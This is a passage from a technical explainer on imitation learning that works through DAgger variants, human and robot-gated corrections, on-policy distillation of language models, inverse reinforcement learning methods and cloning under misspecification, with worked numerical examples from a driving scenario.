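$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \mu H\,\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

This example uses the earlier numbers, H = 100, log|Π| = 20 and n = 1,000, with one point per step. At ten decisions a second, a run lasts ten seconds.

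- If μ = 1, the bound is 2 points. The car drifts slightly off line on a wide straight, and the driver has it back by the next decision.
- If μ = 5, the bound is 10. The car runs onto the grass and earns nothing for the half-second it takes to return.
- If μ = 100, the bound is 200, which is useless because a run is worth only 100. A wrong turn at the start puts the car over the barrier, and no driver can bring it back.

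The definition takes the worst case, so a single cliff is enough to make μ large even if the learner seldom goes near it.

With these numbers, cloning's whole-run bound is also 2, whatever μ is. In this comparison, interaction therefore has the same guarantee at μ = 1 and a weaker one at μ = 5. Foster and colleagues' lower bound rules out a general improvement per run. If each step has its own policy, as in Forward, cloning's guarantee is again the useless 200, while DAgger's is still 2 at μ = 1.

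### Counting answers instead of runs

Asking the demonstrator about every state in a run is wasteful, since neighbouring states are much alike. Li and Zhang propose a version of DAgger called STAGGER, which asks about one randomly chosen state per run and updates the policy after every answer. Their bound has the same form, μH·log|Π|/N, but N is now the number of single answers. Labelling a whole run before updating delays the feedback, and in their analysis this delay increases the number of answers needed by a factor of H.

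In the example, a thousand recorded runs contain 100,000 state-action pairs. If an answer takes three times as much effort as a recorded pair, the same effort yields about 33,300 answers. STAGGER's bound is then 0.06 points at μ = 1, 0.3 at μ = 5 and 6 at μ = 100, compared with 2 for cloning. In general, STAGGER has the better guarantee if the effort ratio C (3 here) is well below R/μ, where R is the largest total reward in a run. With R = 100 and μ = 5, its guarantee is better even if an answer takes nearly 20 times as much effort as a recorded pair.

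This doesn't contradict the lower bound, which counts runs. STAGGER makes a new run for every question, so it has 33,300 chances to encounter a wet track. On a real car, those runs would take more than 90 hours of driving by an unfinished policy, compared with under three hours for the recordings. The method saves the demonstrator effort but requires far more interaction with the environment, which is a good tradeoff in a simulator but often a terrible one on a real track.

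Li and Zhang tested STAGGER on four simulated robots with 1,000 decisions per run, using trained networks as demonstrators. On several of the tasks, STAGGER matched or beat cloning while using half as many labelled states. The gains were smaller on the easier tasks.

### What the method asks of people

Kakade and Sun state the key assumption that the learner can query the demonstrator at any time and in any state. A human demonstrator must therefore judge situations that a competent person would never have got into, usually without seeing the effect of their answers.

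In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016), ten people taught a robot to push one object clear of a cluster. Each person taught it both by steering it and by labelling its own attempts, as in DAgger. After 60 runs, the policies learned from steering succeeded 60% of the time and those learned from labelling 40%. The participants apparently struggled to give labels afterwards.

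In a simulation with a flawless demonstrator, the same researchers found that DAgger did much better with a simple linear policy. The two methods did equally well with deep decision trees, which could represent the demonstrator's behaviour. So in these experiments, labelling helped when the learner was too simple to copy its demonstrator, but it was less reliable when people did it.

Letting the human's actions take effect only part of the time creates a different problem. According to *HG-DAgger*, when control switches at random between the human and the learner, the driver perceives a delay in the steering and overcorrects. In the paper's driving simulation, DAgger became less stable in later rounds, when the learner had control more often. The paper suggests that this perceived delay had made the labels worse.

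The learner also has to drive badly for the method to work. In the real-car experiment in *HG-DAgger*, a safety driver sat ready throughout, and the cars to be avoided were simulated. The human demonstrator saw them on a display and steered with a second wheel. Few teams can arrange a setup like this for every task.

### Taking over

Letting the person take over, as in HG-DAgger, makes labelling much less awkward. In that real-car test, the cloned policy left the road six times, the DAgger policy once and the HG-DAgger policy never, though *HG-DAgger* warns that the test was too small to support firm conclusions.

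Taking over from the robot causes problems, especially in fast or delicate work, because the person reacts late and the sudden change of command can destabilise a moving robot. *CubeDAgger* (Kobayashi, 2026) blends the human's action with those of several trained policies instead of switching between them. With this method, a four-legged robot learned from scratch to scoop up balls with a net after 30 minutes of interaction.

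An operator who takes over from a robot hand can corrupt the training data. When the hand has 20 joints, the operator's fingers are rarely in the same position as the robot's. The robot's fingers jump, and the robot learns from the recording to match the operator's pose rather than to recover from its mistake. In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026) move the robot back to a point before the failure, show the operator both poses to align, and blend the commands over two seconds. After their full procedure, the robot succeeded in all 20 trials on each of five tasks, but the procedure also includes reinforcement learning, so the result can't be attributed to the corrections alone.

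Corrections seem to be more useful than ordinary data. *DexHiL* (2026) gives them extra weight in training. Its robot succeeded at pulling out a tissue 95% of the time after three rounds, compared with 80% when the corrections had no extra weight and 75% without interaction. For folding clothes, *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026) reports a rise from 58% to 93% over three rounds of DAgger, with more data collected on the parts of the task that failed most.

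### Letting the learner ask for help

In robot-gated methods, the learner requests help when it needs it, so people don't have to watch all the time. But the usual signal for requesting help, disagreement among several trained policies, is unreliable. The policies can all choose the same wrong action, or choose different actions when any of them would work.

*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) trains a function to predict when a demonstrator would step in. Training starts with one or two runs under supervision. The function learns to assign −1 to the demonstrator's actions and +1 to learner actions that differ too much from them. Another training term spreads high scores back to the steps that lead up to a mistake, so the learner can ask for help before making it. As the learner improves, fewer of its actions differ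 from the demonstrator's and it asks for help less often.

They compared methods in a driving simulator, allowing each 2,000 steps that required the demonstrator's attention. Watching counted as attention.

| Method | Who starts the correction | Success rate | Total steps driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Nobody | 33% | 2,000 |
| HG-DAgger | Demonstrator | 61% | 2,000 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Learner, when unsure or at risk | 58% | 9,500 |
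| Cai and colleagues' method | Learner, by predicted intervention | 82% | 7,700 |

The demonstrator succeeded 84% of the time, so the new method nearly matched it. But the learner drove almost four times as many steps as under HG-DAgger, most of them unsupervised. The demonstrator was also a trained network, which never gets tired or distracted. The experiment shows that the learner asked at useful moments, but it didn't test how much effort this would save a person.

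Some tasks offer a simpler signal for when to query the human. In *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026), a robot fitting parts together calls the human when the measured contact force differs from the predicted one, so that one person can supervise several robots.

### When the demonstrator is a program

Many of these difficulties disappear if the demonstrator isn't human. The survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) notes that DAgger's demonstrator has usually been another algorithm, because labelling every state is too much work for a person. Training a copy of a program that already works can be useful if the program is too slow or needs information that won't be available later. In Kakade and Sun's example of an off-road car, the demonstrator plans with expensive sensors and heavy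 computation, while the learner has to steer using cheap sensors.

*DreamVLA* (2026) compares corrections with an equal amount of extra demonstration in simulation. It trains a policy for a humanoid robot on 800 runs in total, either with three rounds of DAgger or with successful demonstrations only. Over 100 trials per task, the success rates on the four tasks were 54%, 60%, 69% and 18% with DAgger, compared with 0%, 54%, 57% and 0% with demonstrations only. The gains on the first and last tasks are too large to be chance, but the six-point gain on the second could easily be.

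Querying the demonstrator may add little if recordings already contain what the learner needs. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau, 2026) used optimisation programs to demonstrate how to assign arriving patients to doctors. DAgger gave a large improvement mainly when the program had advance information about which patients would arrive. The learner lacked this information, so it couldn't reproduce the program's decisions and ended up in different situations from the program. When the program planned under the same uncertainty as the learner, cloning already worked well.

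Where no suitable program exists, an AI agent may be able to take its place. In *Agentic-Teacher* (2026), an agent finds a robot policy's failures, works out successful corrections and adds them to the training data. The method needs a reliable check of whether the task succeeded and, according to the paper, even successful corrections can be repetitive or fit the policy badly.

### On-policy distillation of language models

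Language models suit interactive imitation particularly well. A small model fine-tuned on a larger one's answers learns to continue the larger model's text, but when it is used, it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. *On-policy distillation* trains it on its own text instead. "On-policy" means the data come from the policy being trained, and "distillation" means transferring a large model's abilities to a smaller one. The papers call the demonstrator the teacher and the learner the student.

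The learner writes an answer to a prompt. The larger model reads this answer and, at every position, gives its own probabilities for the next token. Training then adjusts the learner's probabilities towards the larger model's, and the updated learner writes new answers. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the most common version, which scores only the token y_t that the learner actually wrote after the prompt x and the earlier tokens y_{<t}:

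$$\ell_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_E(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose the learner wrote a token that it had given a probability of 0.5. If the larger model gives that token a probability of 0.05, the loss is 2.3 and training makes the token less likely. If the larger model gives it 0.9, the loss is −0.6 and training makes it more likely. The average loss over the tokens the learner might write equals the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical.

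In the example of the driver at the cone, reverse divergence gives different losses from cloning's log loss. A learner that always passes on the left has a loss of only 0.7, although the driver goes right half the time, but a learner that ever hits the cone has an infinite loss if the driver never does. These losses are sensible when either side will do, but reverse divergence can make a model's writing less varied. *Beyond Token Alignment* (2026) mentions a remedy that adds the opposite divergence wherever the larger model's predictions are uncertain.

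The same paper traces the approach back to ImitKD, a 2020 method that queried a larger model on text a smaller model had begun. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) applies it at an earlier stage of training, where the learner continues passages from ordinary documents and a larger model scores the continuations.

Querying the demonstrator takes little compute here, because the larger model can score the learner's whole answer in one parallel pass. It also doesn't get tired or lose track when the learner writes something odd every few words. Most of the remaining compute goes to generating new answers from the learner for every update.

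A larger model may still give poor guidance on text it would never have written. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the benefit depends on what the larger model can offer in the states the learner reaches. For instance, if the learner has started on a hopeless proof, the larger model's most probable next token may continue it.

The standard method also needs access to the larger model's token probabilities, and the two models normally have to divide text into the same tokens. *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) extends the method to models from different families. If a provider returns only finished text, the larger model can still continue an answer that the learner began. Those continuations start from the learner's mistakes, but the learner then trains on them as fixed recordings.

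## The case for learning the reward

An interactive learner recovers from its mistakes because someone tells it what to do in the states those mistakes lead to. Inverse RL replaces that person with a reward function. The learner can use a candidate reward to score any state it reaches, including states the demonstrator never visited, so it doesn't need the demonstrator after the demonstrations are recorded.

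### Succinct, robust and transferable

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) gave the best-known justification for learning the reward. They wrote that the whole field of RL presupposes that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line quoted in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*. This is an assumption researchers make, and nobody has proved it as a theorem. It also combines three separate claims, any of which can be false while the others are true.

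A reward is more succinct than a policy if it takes fewer numbers to write down, which isn't always the case. On a track with 1,000 points and three steering choices, a table with a reward for every point and choice has 3,000 entries, as many as a table of action probabilities. The reward is shorter only if the driver's preferences depend on a few features, such as speed and distance from the barrier, and the dynamics account for the rest of the behaviour. Even then, it may not take fewer demonstrations to learn.

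A reward is robust if it still applies when something goes wrong. Suppose a gust of wind pushes the car onto a line that no recording covers. A cloned policy has to extrapolate from the recordings, but a reward for making progress and avoiding the barrier still applies. This helps only if the learned reward is accurate outside the recorded states and the learner can work out, or has already practised, what to do there.

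A reward is transferable if it produces good behaviour on a different track or in a car with worse tyres. It must capture what the driver wants without depending on how the original car responded. A value function does not transfer in this way because it adds up future rewards under particular dynamics. A learned reward may not transfer either, because many rewards are consistent with the same recordings.

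### Feature matching

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) built their method on the idea that a reward describes a task succinctly. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of k features, φ₁ to φ_k, chosen by the designer and with values between 0 and 1. The weights w are unknown, but their absolute values add up to at most 1. Abbeel and Ng remarked that they could both drive competently but couldn't confidently write down such weights for driving well.

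Under this assumption, a policy's return depends only on how much of each feature it collects. Abbeel and Ng discount later steps, but it is simpler here to take averages over a run of H steps:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\phi(s_h)\Big], \qquad \frac{J(\pi_E) - J(\pi)}{H} = w \cdot \big(\mu(\pi_E) - \mu(\pi)\big) \le \big\|\mu(\pi_E) - \mu(\pi)\big\|_2$$

The inequality holds for every allowed set of weights. A learner that matches the driver's feature averages therefore matches the driver's return without ever finding the true weights. The algorithm gets there in a loop:

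1. Compute the driver's feature averages from the recordings, and start with any policy.
2. Propose weights under which the driver beats every policy found so far by the widest possible margin.
3. Find the best policy for those weights.
4. Measure its feature averages and compare them with the driver's.
5. Stop if the gap is small enough. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler version, the projection method, which replaces the search for the widest margin with geometry. It can be worked through by hand with two features. The first is 1 when the car is at full speed, and the second is 1 when it is within a metre of the barrier. The recordings give averages of (0.6, 0.2), so the driver is at full speed 60% of the time and near the barrier 20% of the time. The learner's first policy drives at full speed less often, with averages of (0.2, 0.2).

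The driver's averages minus the learner's are (0.4, 0), a gap of 0.4. The method uses this difference as the first weights, so full speed earns 0.4 per step and being near the barrier doesn't affect the reward. The best policy for this reward always drives at full speed, but it spends 80% of its time near the barrier, so its averages are (1.0, 0.8).

Neither policy resembles the driver. But if the car picks one of them by lottery before each lap, its averages can lie anywhere on the line between (0.2, 0.2) and (1.0, 0.8). The point on that line closest to the driver uses the flat-out policy in a fraction λ of laps:

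$$\lambda = \frac{(0.4,\,0)\cdot(0.8,\,0.6)}{0.8^2 + 0.6^2} = 0.32$$

The lottery's averages are then (0.456, 0.392). Subtracting them from the driver's gives the new weights, (0.144, −0.192), and a gap of 0.24. The reward now penalises being near the barrier, and this penalty comes from comparing the flat-out policy with the recordings.

Suppose the best policy for the new weights has averages of (0.7, 0.2). The next projection reduces the gap to about 0.06, so the lottery's average score per step is within 0.06 of the driver's for any allowed weights. But the lottery still picks the flat-out policy on 8% of laps. To avoid that, the designer can inspect the policies and choose one, as Abbeel and Ng did in their driving experiments.

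The demonstrator need not be available during learning because the learner uses the recordings only once, to compute k averages. All later data come from the learner's own policies. Steps 3 and 4 do need the environment. Abbeel and Ng's basic version assumes known dynamics and an exact solver, but they allow approximate solvers and estimates from sampled runs, so the method can also use a simulator or plain rollouts.

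Abbeel and Ng used a driving simulator in which one of them demonstrated five styles for two minutes each, and the algorithm ran for 30 rounds per style. When the driver avoided other cars, the algorithm gave collisions a weight of −0.08. When the driver hit as many cars as possible, the weight was +0.23, and the learned policy was in collision 13% of the time, compared with 12% in the demonstration. In a third style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars, but the algorithm still gave collisions a slightly positive weight. The weights produced the right behaviour but didn't reliably describe what the driver wanted, and Abbeel and Ng make no guarantee about them.

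### A game over the weights

A learner that matches the driver's averages also matches the driver's faults. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, avoid this if the designer knows which features are good. They define every feature so that more of it is better, for example distance from the barrier instead of closeness to it. The weights can't be negative and add up to 1. The learner then looks for the lottery over policies, ψ, that does best against the least favourable weights:

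$$v^* = \max_{\psi} \min_{w} \; \big[\, w \cdot \mu(\psi) - w \cdot \mu(\pi_E) \,\big]$$

This is a zero-sum game in which one player picks a policy and the other picks a reward. The value v* is never negative, because for any fixed weights some policy does at least as well as the driver. If v* is positive, the learner beats the driver under every allowed reward.

Their algorithm starts with equal weights and solves for a policy. It then reduces the weights of features most where the learner is furthest ahead of the driver, so the next reward emphasises the features where the learner is behind. After the last round, the car picks one of the policies at random. The number of rounds needed grows with ln k, compared with k ln k in Abbeel and Ng's analysis.

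Syed and Schapire compared the two methods in a driving simulator with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. One demonstrator drove fast and didn't care about collisions, causing 1.1 per second. Feature matching reproduced that rate, while the game's policy was just as fast but had 0.5 collisions per second. Another demonstrator drove slowly, tried to hit cars and kept leaving the road. Feature matching copied this behaviour, while the game's policy drove at medium speed and did neither. The algorithm produced the same figures with no demonstrations at all, so in this case the improvement came from the designer's knowledge of which features were good. A designer who isn't sure whether a feature is good can include both the feature and its negative, but the learner then goes back to matching the demonstrator.

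The game has the same environment requirements as feature matching. Syed and Schapire also sketch a version for unknown dynamics, which estimates the dynamics from the recordings and assumes that any rarely recorded move leads to a dead end. This version needs no environment access, but the number of recordings that guarantees success grows with the cube of the number of states.

### Maximum entropy

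Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected that many different policies and lotteries have the same feature averages, and feature matching gives no reason to prefer one. Their answer is to choose the distribution over runs that matches the driver's features and is otherwise as random as possible. If the dynamics involve no chance, a run τ has the probability

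$$P(\tau \mid w) = \frac{e^{\,w \cdot f(\tau)}}{Z(w)}$$

where f(τ) lists the run's feature totals and Z(w) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Runs with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a run about 2.7 times as likely. The model therefore allows for a driver who sometimes takes a slightly worse route.

The learner chooses the weights that make the recordings most probable. The gradient of the log-likelihood, averaged over the recorded runs, shows how to change them:

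$$\nabla_w = \underbrace{\tilde f}_{\text{recorded totals}} - \underbrace{\sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid w)\, f(\tau)}_{\text{totals the current reward predicts}}$$

If taxi drivers pass two stop signs on an average trip and the current reward predicts five, the gradient for stop signs is 2 − 5 = −3, so their weight falls. When the gradient reaches zero, the predicted totals equal the recorded ones, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies.

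The algorithm works backwards from the end of a run to get the probability of each action in each state, then forwards from the start to compute the expected number of visits to each state. This avoids listing every possible run, which would take far too long. Both passes use the transition probabilities, so the original method requires known dynamics. It doesn't need rollouts, and it doesn't query the driver because it only compares its predictions with a fixed set of recordings.

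If the dynamics involve chance, Ziebart and colleagues' formula is only an approximation. A later version, maximum causal entropy, measures the randomness in the choice of actions but not in how the environment responds. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation of inverse RL at the time.

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, where the road map supplied the dynamics. The map had over 300,000 road segments, but the reward used only 22 features, such as road type and left turns. They trained on about 1,850 trips. On new trips, the predicted route covered 79% of the distance the taxi drove, compared with 72% for the fastest route. The reward used the same weights for every destination, so it is a good example of a succinct reward.

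### Adversarial imitation

All of these methods depend on well-chosen features. If a driver is careful with the tyres and no feature measures tyre wear, a learner can match the driver on every feature and still ruin the tyres.

Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* points out that Abbeel and Ng's reward works as a classifier, since each new set of weights separates the driver from the policies found so far. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, train such a classifier directly. Their method, GAIL, uses a neural network called the discriminator, which can score any state and action without a list of features. Its output D(s,a) estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner. Training repeats three steps:

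1. Run the current policy in the environment.
2. Update the discriminator to tell the learner's state-action pairs from the recorded ones.
3. Change the policy slightly to increase its total reward, where each step earns −log D(s,a).

If the discriminator gives a state-action pair a 0.9 probability of coming from the learner, the reward is 0.1, and if the probability is 0.1, the reward is 2.3. The policy therefore moves towards states and actions that look like the demonstrator's.

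Ho and Ermon prove that learning a reward and then optimising it amounts to bringing the learner's distribution over states and actions close to the demonstrator's. The set of allowed rewards determines how closeness is measured. If rewards must be weighted sums of features, the result is a version of feature matching or of Syed and Schapire's game. With GAIL's discriminator, the measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

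When the learner's behaviour is identical to the demonstrator's, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, so every action earns the same reward. A successful run of GAIL therefore produces a good policy but no useful reward, so *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* doesn't fully count GAIL as inverse RL. GAIL doesn't provide a succinct, transferable description of the task, but it still lets the learner practise in the states it reaches.

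From the demonstrator, GAIL needs only recorded runs, which supply all the positive examples for its discriminator. It doesn't query the demonstrator. Ho and Ermon tested it on nine simulated control tasks, using about 50 state-action pairs from each recorded run. On the harder tasks, it almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance, whatever the size of the dataset. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the demonstrator every time, while cloning never got above 60%. On Reacher, a simple arm task, cloning needed fewer recordings than GAIL.

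### What the learner gets from its own runs

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* gives an example of what a learner can discover through practice. A car on a three-lane road earns a point per step in the left or middle lane and nothing in the right one. The driver always stays in the middle. At the second step, a fault makes the learner drift one lane to the right with a probability of 0.1, and it then goes straight for the rest of the run. If it copies the driver's first action, it starts in the middle and loses 9.9 points on average over 100 steps. If it tries the alternatives and adds up the reward, it finds that it should move left first, because the drift then takes it only to the middle lane. The recordings can't show this move, because the driver had no such fault.

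This works only if the learner's candidate rewards score the left and middle lanes the same. The driver never used the left lane, so a discriminator like GAIL's, which can score every lane separately, would penalise driving there and push the learner back to the middle. A small class of rewards can therefore reduce the data the learner needs and also determine which differences from the driver don't matter.

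Practice also gives a guarantee. If the learner's complete runs score within ε per step of the driver's under every candidate reward, and the true reward is one of the candidates, then the learner's return over H steps is within Hε of the driver's. The bound grows with H rather than H² because the scores already include the consequences of each mistake. Ho and Ermon, like many others, present this as a major advantage over cloning. Foster and colleagues' later result weakens the argument, since cloning's loss also grows only linearly under their conditions.

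### The price of the inner loop

Each new reward requires solving a new RL problem. With 100 features and a designer who accepts a loss of 0.1 per step, Syed and Schapire's guarantee requires about 18,700 rounds. Abbeel and Ng's 30 rounds suggest that far fewer can be enough in practice, but even one round may take a lot of computation.

*Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes the worst case as a tree in which each action chooses a branch and only one end has a reward. The learner may have to search the whole tree to find the reward, which can move to another end in the next round. GAIL takes a small policy step each round instead of fully solving that round's problem, but this doesn't remove the difficulty. Ho and Ermon report that GAIL needed about as much interaction as ordinary RL had needed to train the demonstrators using the true reward.

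Much of this search is unnecessary. The learner only has to match the demonstrator, and the recordings already show a route through the tree. *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes this precise for a learner that produces a policy π_i for each reward f_i over N rounds:

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\bar\pi) \le \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[J(\pi_E, f_i) - J(\pi_i, f_i)\big] + H\gamma_N$$

Here π̄ picks one of the N policies at random, J(π, f) is the return under reward f, and γ_N, which shrinks to zero, is the regret per step of the rule that chooses the rewards. The bound doesn't involve the best policy for each reward, so the policies only need to do as well as the demonstrator on average, even if another policy would score far higher.

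### Using the recordings to shorten the search

One way to do this is to start runs from demonstrated states. The learner picks a random step of a recorded run, starts there, takes a random action and follows its current policy to the end. It uses the score to judge whether the action was good. One step from the end of the tree, it has only two actions to compare. With two actions and 50 steps, a full search can mean trying about 10^15 sequences. For a learner that starts from demonstrated states, the corresponding term in the bound is H³ times the square of the number of actions, where H is the number of steps. That comes to 500,000, before factors for accuracy and class size.

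This requires a simulator with restarts. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an alternative for real robots. Many RL algorithms learn from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions. The designer can add the demonstrator's transitions to the buffer and label them with high rewards, so the learner can train on the demonstrated route before finding it itself. Wu and Choudhury (2024), in *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping*, also use the demonstrator's actions to estimate future rewards. On four simulated robots, their methods reached 70% of the demonstrator's performance 2 to 18 times as fast as a maximum-entropy baseline.

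*Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* develops two algorithms, HyPE and HyPER. HyPE trains its value function on a mixture of recorded and new transitions. It needs only plain rollouts, but the theory behind its efficiency relies on strong assumptions about the environment and the class of value functions. HyPER fits a model of the dynamics to the same mixture and restarts from demonstrated states inside the model. This avoids restarts in the real environment but requires an accurate model.

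The paper compares these algorithms with FILTER, which mixes ordinary starts with starts from demonstrated states. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot has to find its way through a large maze:

| Method | Environment access | Reward in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | None | The reference point |
| FILTER | Restarts from recorded states | Zero |
| HyPE | Plain rollouts | Below cloning |
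| HyPE with restarts | Restarts from recorded states | Above cloning |
| HyPER | Plain rollouts and a learned model | Above cloning |

HyPER matched cloning with about a tenth of the interaction that HyPE with restarts needed. In earlier work, FILTER did well in these mazes, but its best results also used recorded transitions in training. The details matter a lot in the maze, where cloning beat two of the inverse RL methods without any interaction.

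In the walking tests from both *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and the earlier paper on FILTER, cloning could already match the demonstrator with the number of recordings provided, so the researchers made the tasks harder by sometimes replacing the policy's action with a random one. HyPE and HyPER then performed best, even though HyPER had only 150,000 steps in the environment and the other methods had a million. These results are good evidence that learning from practice helps when random disturbances push the robot off course, but they don't show that inverse RL is better on the undisturbed tasks.

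One can also learn a value function directly from the recordings and derive the reward from it, which removes the inner loop. But a value function depends on the dynamics, so recordings from cars with different tyres may give inconsistent estimates. *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that this is less of a problem for language models, because their dynamics are always the same.

### Learning rewards for Google Maps

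Learning a reward is much easier on road networks because the dynamics are known and finding the best route takes little computation. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) learned a reward from 110 million recorded trips on a map with 200 million states. The final training run took 1.4 GPU-years. Worldwide, the share of car trips for which the predicted route exactly matched the one taken rose from 42.8% with hand-tuned penalties to 49.6% with the learned reward, a relative gain of about 16%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, the gain was 24%.

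To limit computation in the inner loop, the researchers model drivers' choices as partly random for only the first ten steps away from the recorded route, and use a standard shortest-path search beyond that. In their tests, this method trained 70% faster than maximum-entropy inverse RL and was slightly more accurate.

Google's researchers chose to learn a reward mainly because there are so many possible destinations. With S road segments and A possible turns, a table of rewards has about S × A entries, and the same entries work for every destination. A table for a policy needs S times as many, because the right turn depends on the destination, which could be any of the S segments. With a learned reward, Google can score every road segment once, store the results and run a fast search for each request, whereas a learned policy would have to run at every step of every route.

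The study has no cloned policy for comparison, so it is evidence only that a learned reward beats hand-tuning. The choice of inverse RL algorithm made little difference, as the best one beat the next best by 0.4% for cars and 0.2% for two-wheelers. The size of the reward model mattered more. In nine test cities, the hand-tuned penalties matched 42.7% of car trips exactly, a linear reward matched 45.5%, and the largest model matched 50.3%.

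That model had 360 million parameters, most of them adjustments to individual road segments, so it was hardly succinct. Some of the adjustments corrected errors in the map, such as a road in Nottingham wrongly marked as private because of a gate that is never closed. A correction like this helps with every trip along that road, whatever the destination, but not with trips elsewhere. The researchers trained a separate reward for each region, and each predicted routes less accurately outside its own region.

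## When cloning fails, and which kind of access repairs it

Cloning needs no simulator, test laps or driver's attention during training, all of which cost money. With the log loss, its shortfall grows at most linearly with the length of the run, provided that the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy, can match actions exactly and sees whatever the demonstrator acts on. Extra access is worth paying for mainly when one of these conditions fails, and the right kind depends on which one fails.

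### A policy class that is too small

*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) divides the learner's shortfall into three parts. Optimisation error comes from an imperfect search through the candidate policies, finite-sample error from too few recordings, and misspecification error from a policy class that doesn't contain the demonstrator's policy. More computing time or data doesn't reduce misspecification error. This error is common in robotics, because a humanoid robot can't move exactly as a person does, and even two robots of the same model differ after some wear.

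*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that even when one candidate is nearly right, a far worse one can have a lower log loss, so cloning can choose the worse one. Suppose a lap has 100 steps and there are two candidates. Candidate A copies the driver perfectly on dry laps, but on the 1% of laps that are wet it gives the driver's action a probability of only 0.01 at each step. Candidate B gives the driver's action a probability of 0.96 at every step of every lap.

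| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Average log loss per lap | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Laps with at least one wrong action | 1% | 98% |

Cloning picks B because the few wet laps count so heavily against A. More recordings only make this choice more certain. In general, if the best candidate's runs are at a squared Hellinger distance of ε² from the demonstrator's, cloning can end up at a distance of order ε²H even with unlimited data. If a good candidate ever gives zero probability to an action the driver takes, the result can be as bad as possible.

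The recordings do contain enough information to choose A. Rohatgi and colleagues use a method from statistics, the ρ-estimator, which compares candidates in pairs and limits how much any one run can count:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi}\, \max_{\pi' \in \Pi}\, \sum_{i=1}^{n} \tau\Big(\prod_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_h^i \mid s_h^i)}{\pi'(a_h^i \mid s_h^i)}\Big), \qquad \tau(x) = \frac{\sqrt{1/x}-1}{\sqrt{1/x}+1}$$

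The function τ lies between −1 and 1, and negative values favour π. On a dry lap, A makes the recording 59 times as probable as B does, so τ is −0.77. On a wet lap, τ is just below its maximum of 1. The average is −0.75, so A is chosen. The chosen policy's distance from the demonstrator is within a constant factor of the best candidate's, whatever the horizon. For a neural network, however, the method requires solving a min-max problem over products of H ratios, which Rohatgi and colleagues consider impractical.

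Being able to query the demonstrator doesn't always help. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that methods which fit each step in turn, including the interactive Forward algorithm, can't avoid the factor of H. However, the misspecification in their construction is only 2^(−H), and they leave open whether other interactive methods do better. Viano and colleagues identify one case in which queries do help, when the learner can represent the demonstrator's value function but not the policy.

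Efficient algorithms that learn from recordings alone seem unlikely to solve the problem completely, because under a standard cryptographic assumption none can stop the factor from growing with H, even for simple linear models. Rohatgi and colleagues find a partial remedy for models with only two possible tokens, where learning in blocks of K steps reduces the factor to H/K for any fixed K.

All these guarantees compare distributions over complete runs. If every candidate departs from the driver somewhere on every lap, they are all at the maximum distance from the driver, and the guarantees give no reason to prefer one, even though one may clip a kerb where another hits the barrier. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue that a learner which must make some mistakes has to act in the environment to find out which ones are serious.

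If the learner knows the dynamics, it can calculate which states and actions each candidate would produce and choose the candidate closest to the recordings. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that this needs few demonstrations and that the loss grows only linearly with the horizon. But the method compares every pair of candidates, which is infeasible for neural networks. No method can be efficient in general, because in the worst case the learner needs a number of queries exponential in the horizon, either to the demonstrator or to a simulator that can start from any state. This holds even if the demonstrator reports exact values for actions.

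A practical method therefore needs a condition on the task. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues require that, in the states where the learner practises, its policy class can choose actions nearly as good as the best ones under every candidate reward. Write ε_Π for the amount by which the class falls short. With enough recordings, inverse RL that restarts from demonstrated states then satisfies

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; H\varepsilon_\Pi + H^2\varepsilon + H\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{R}|}{m}}$$

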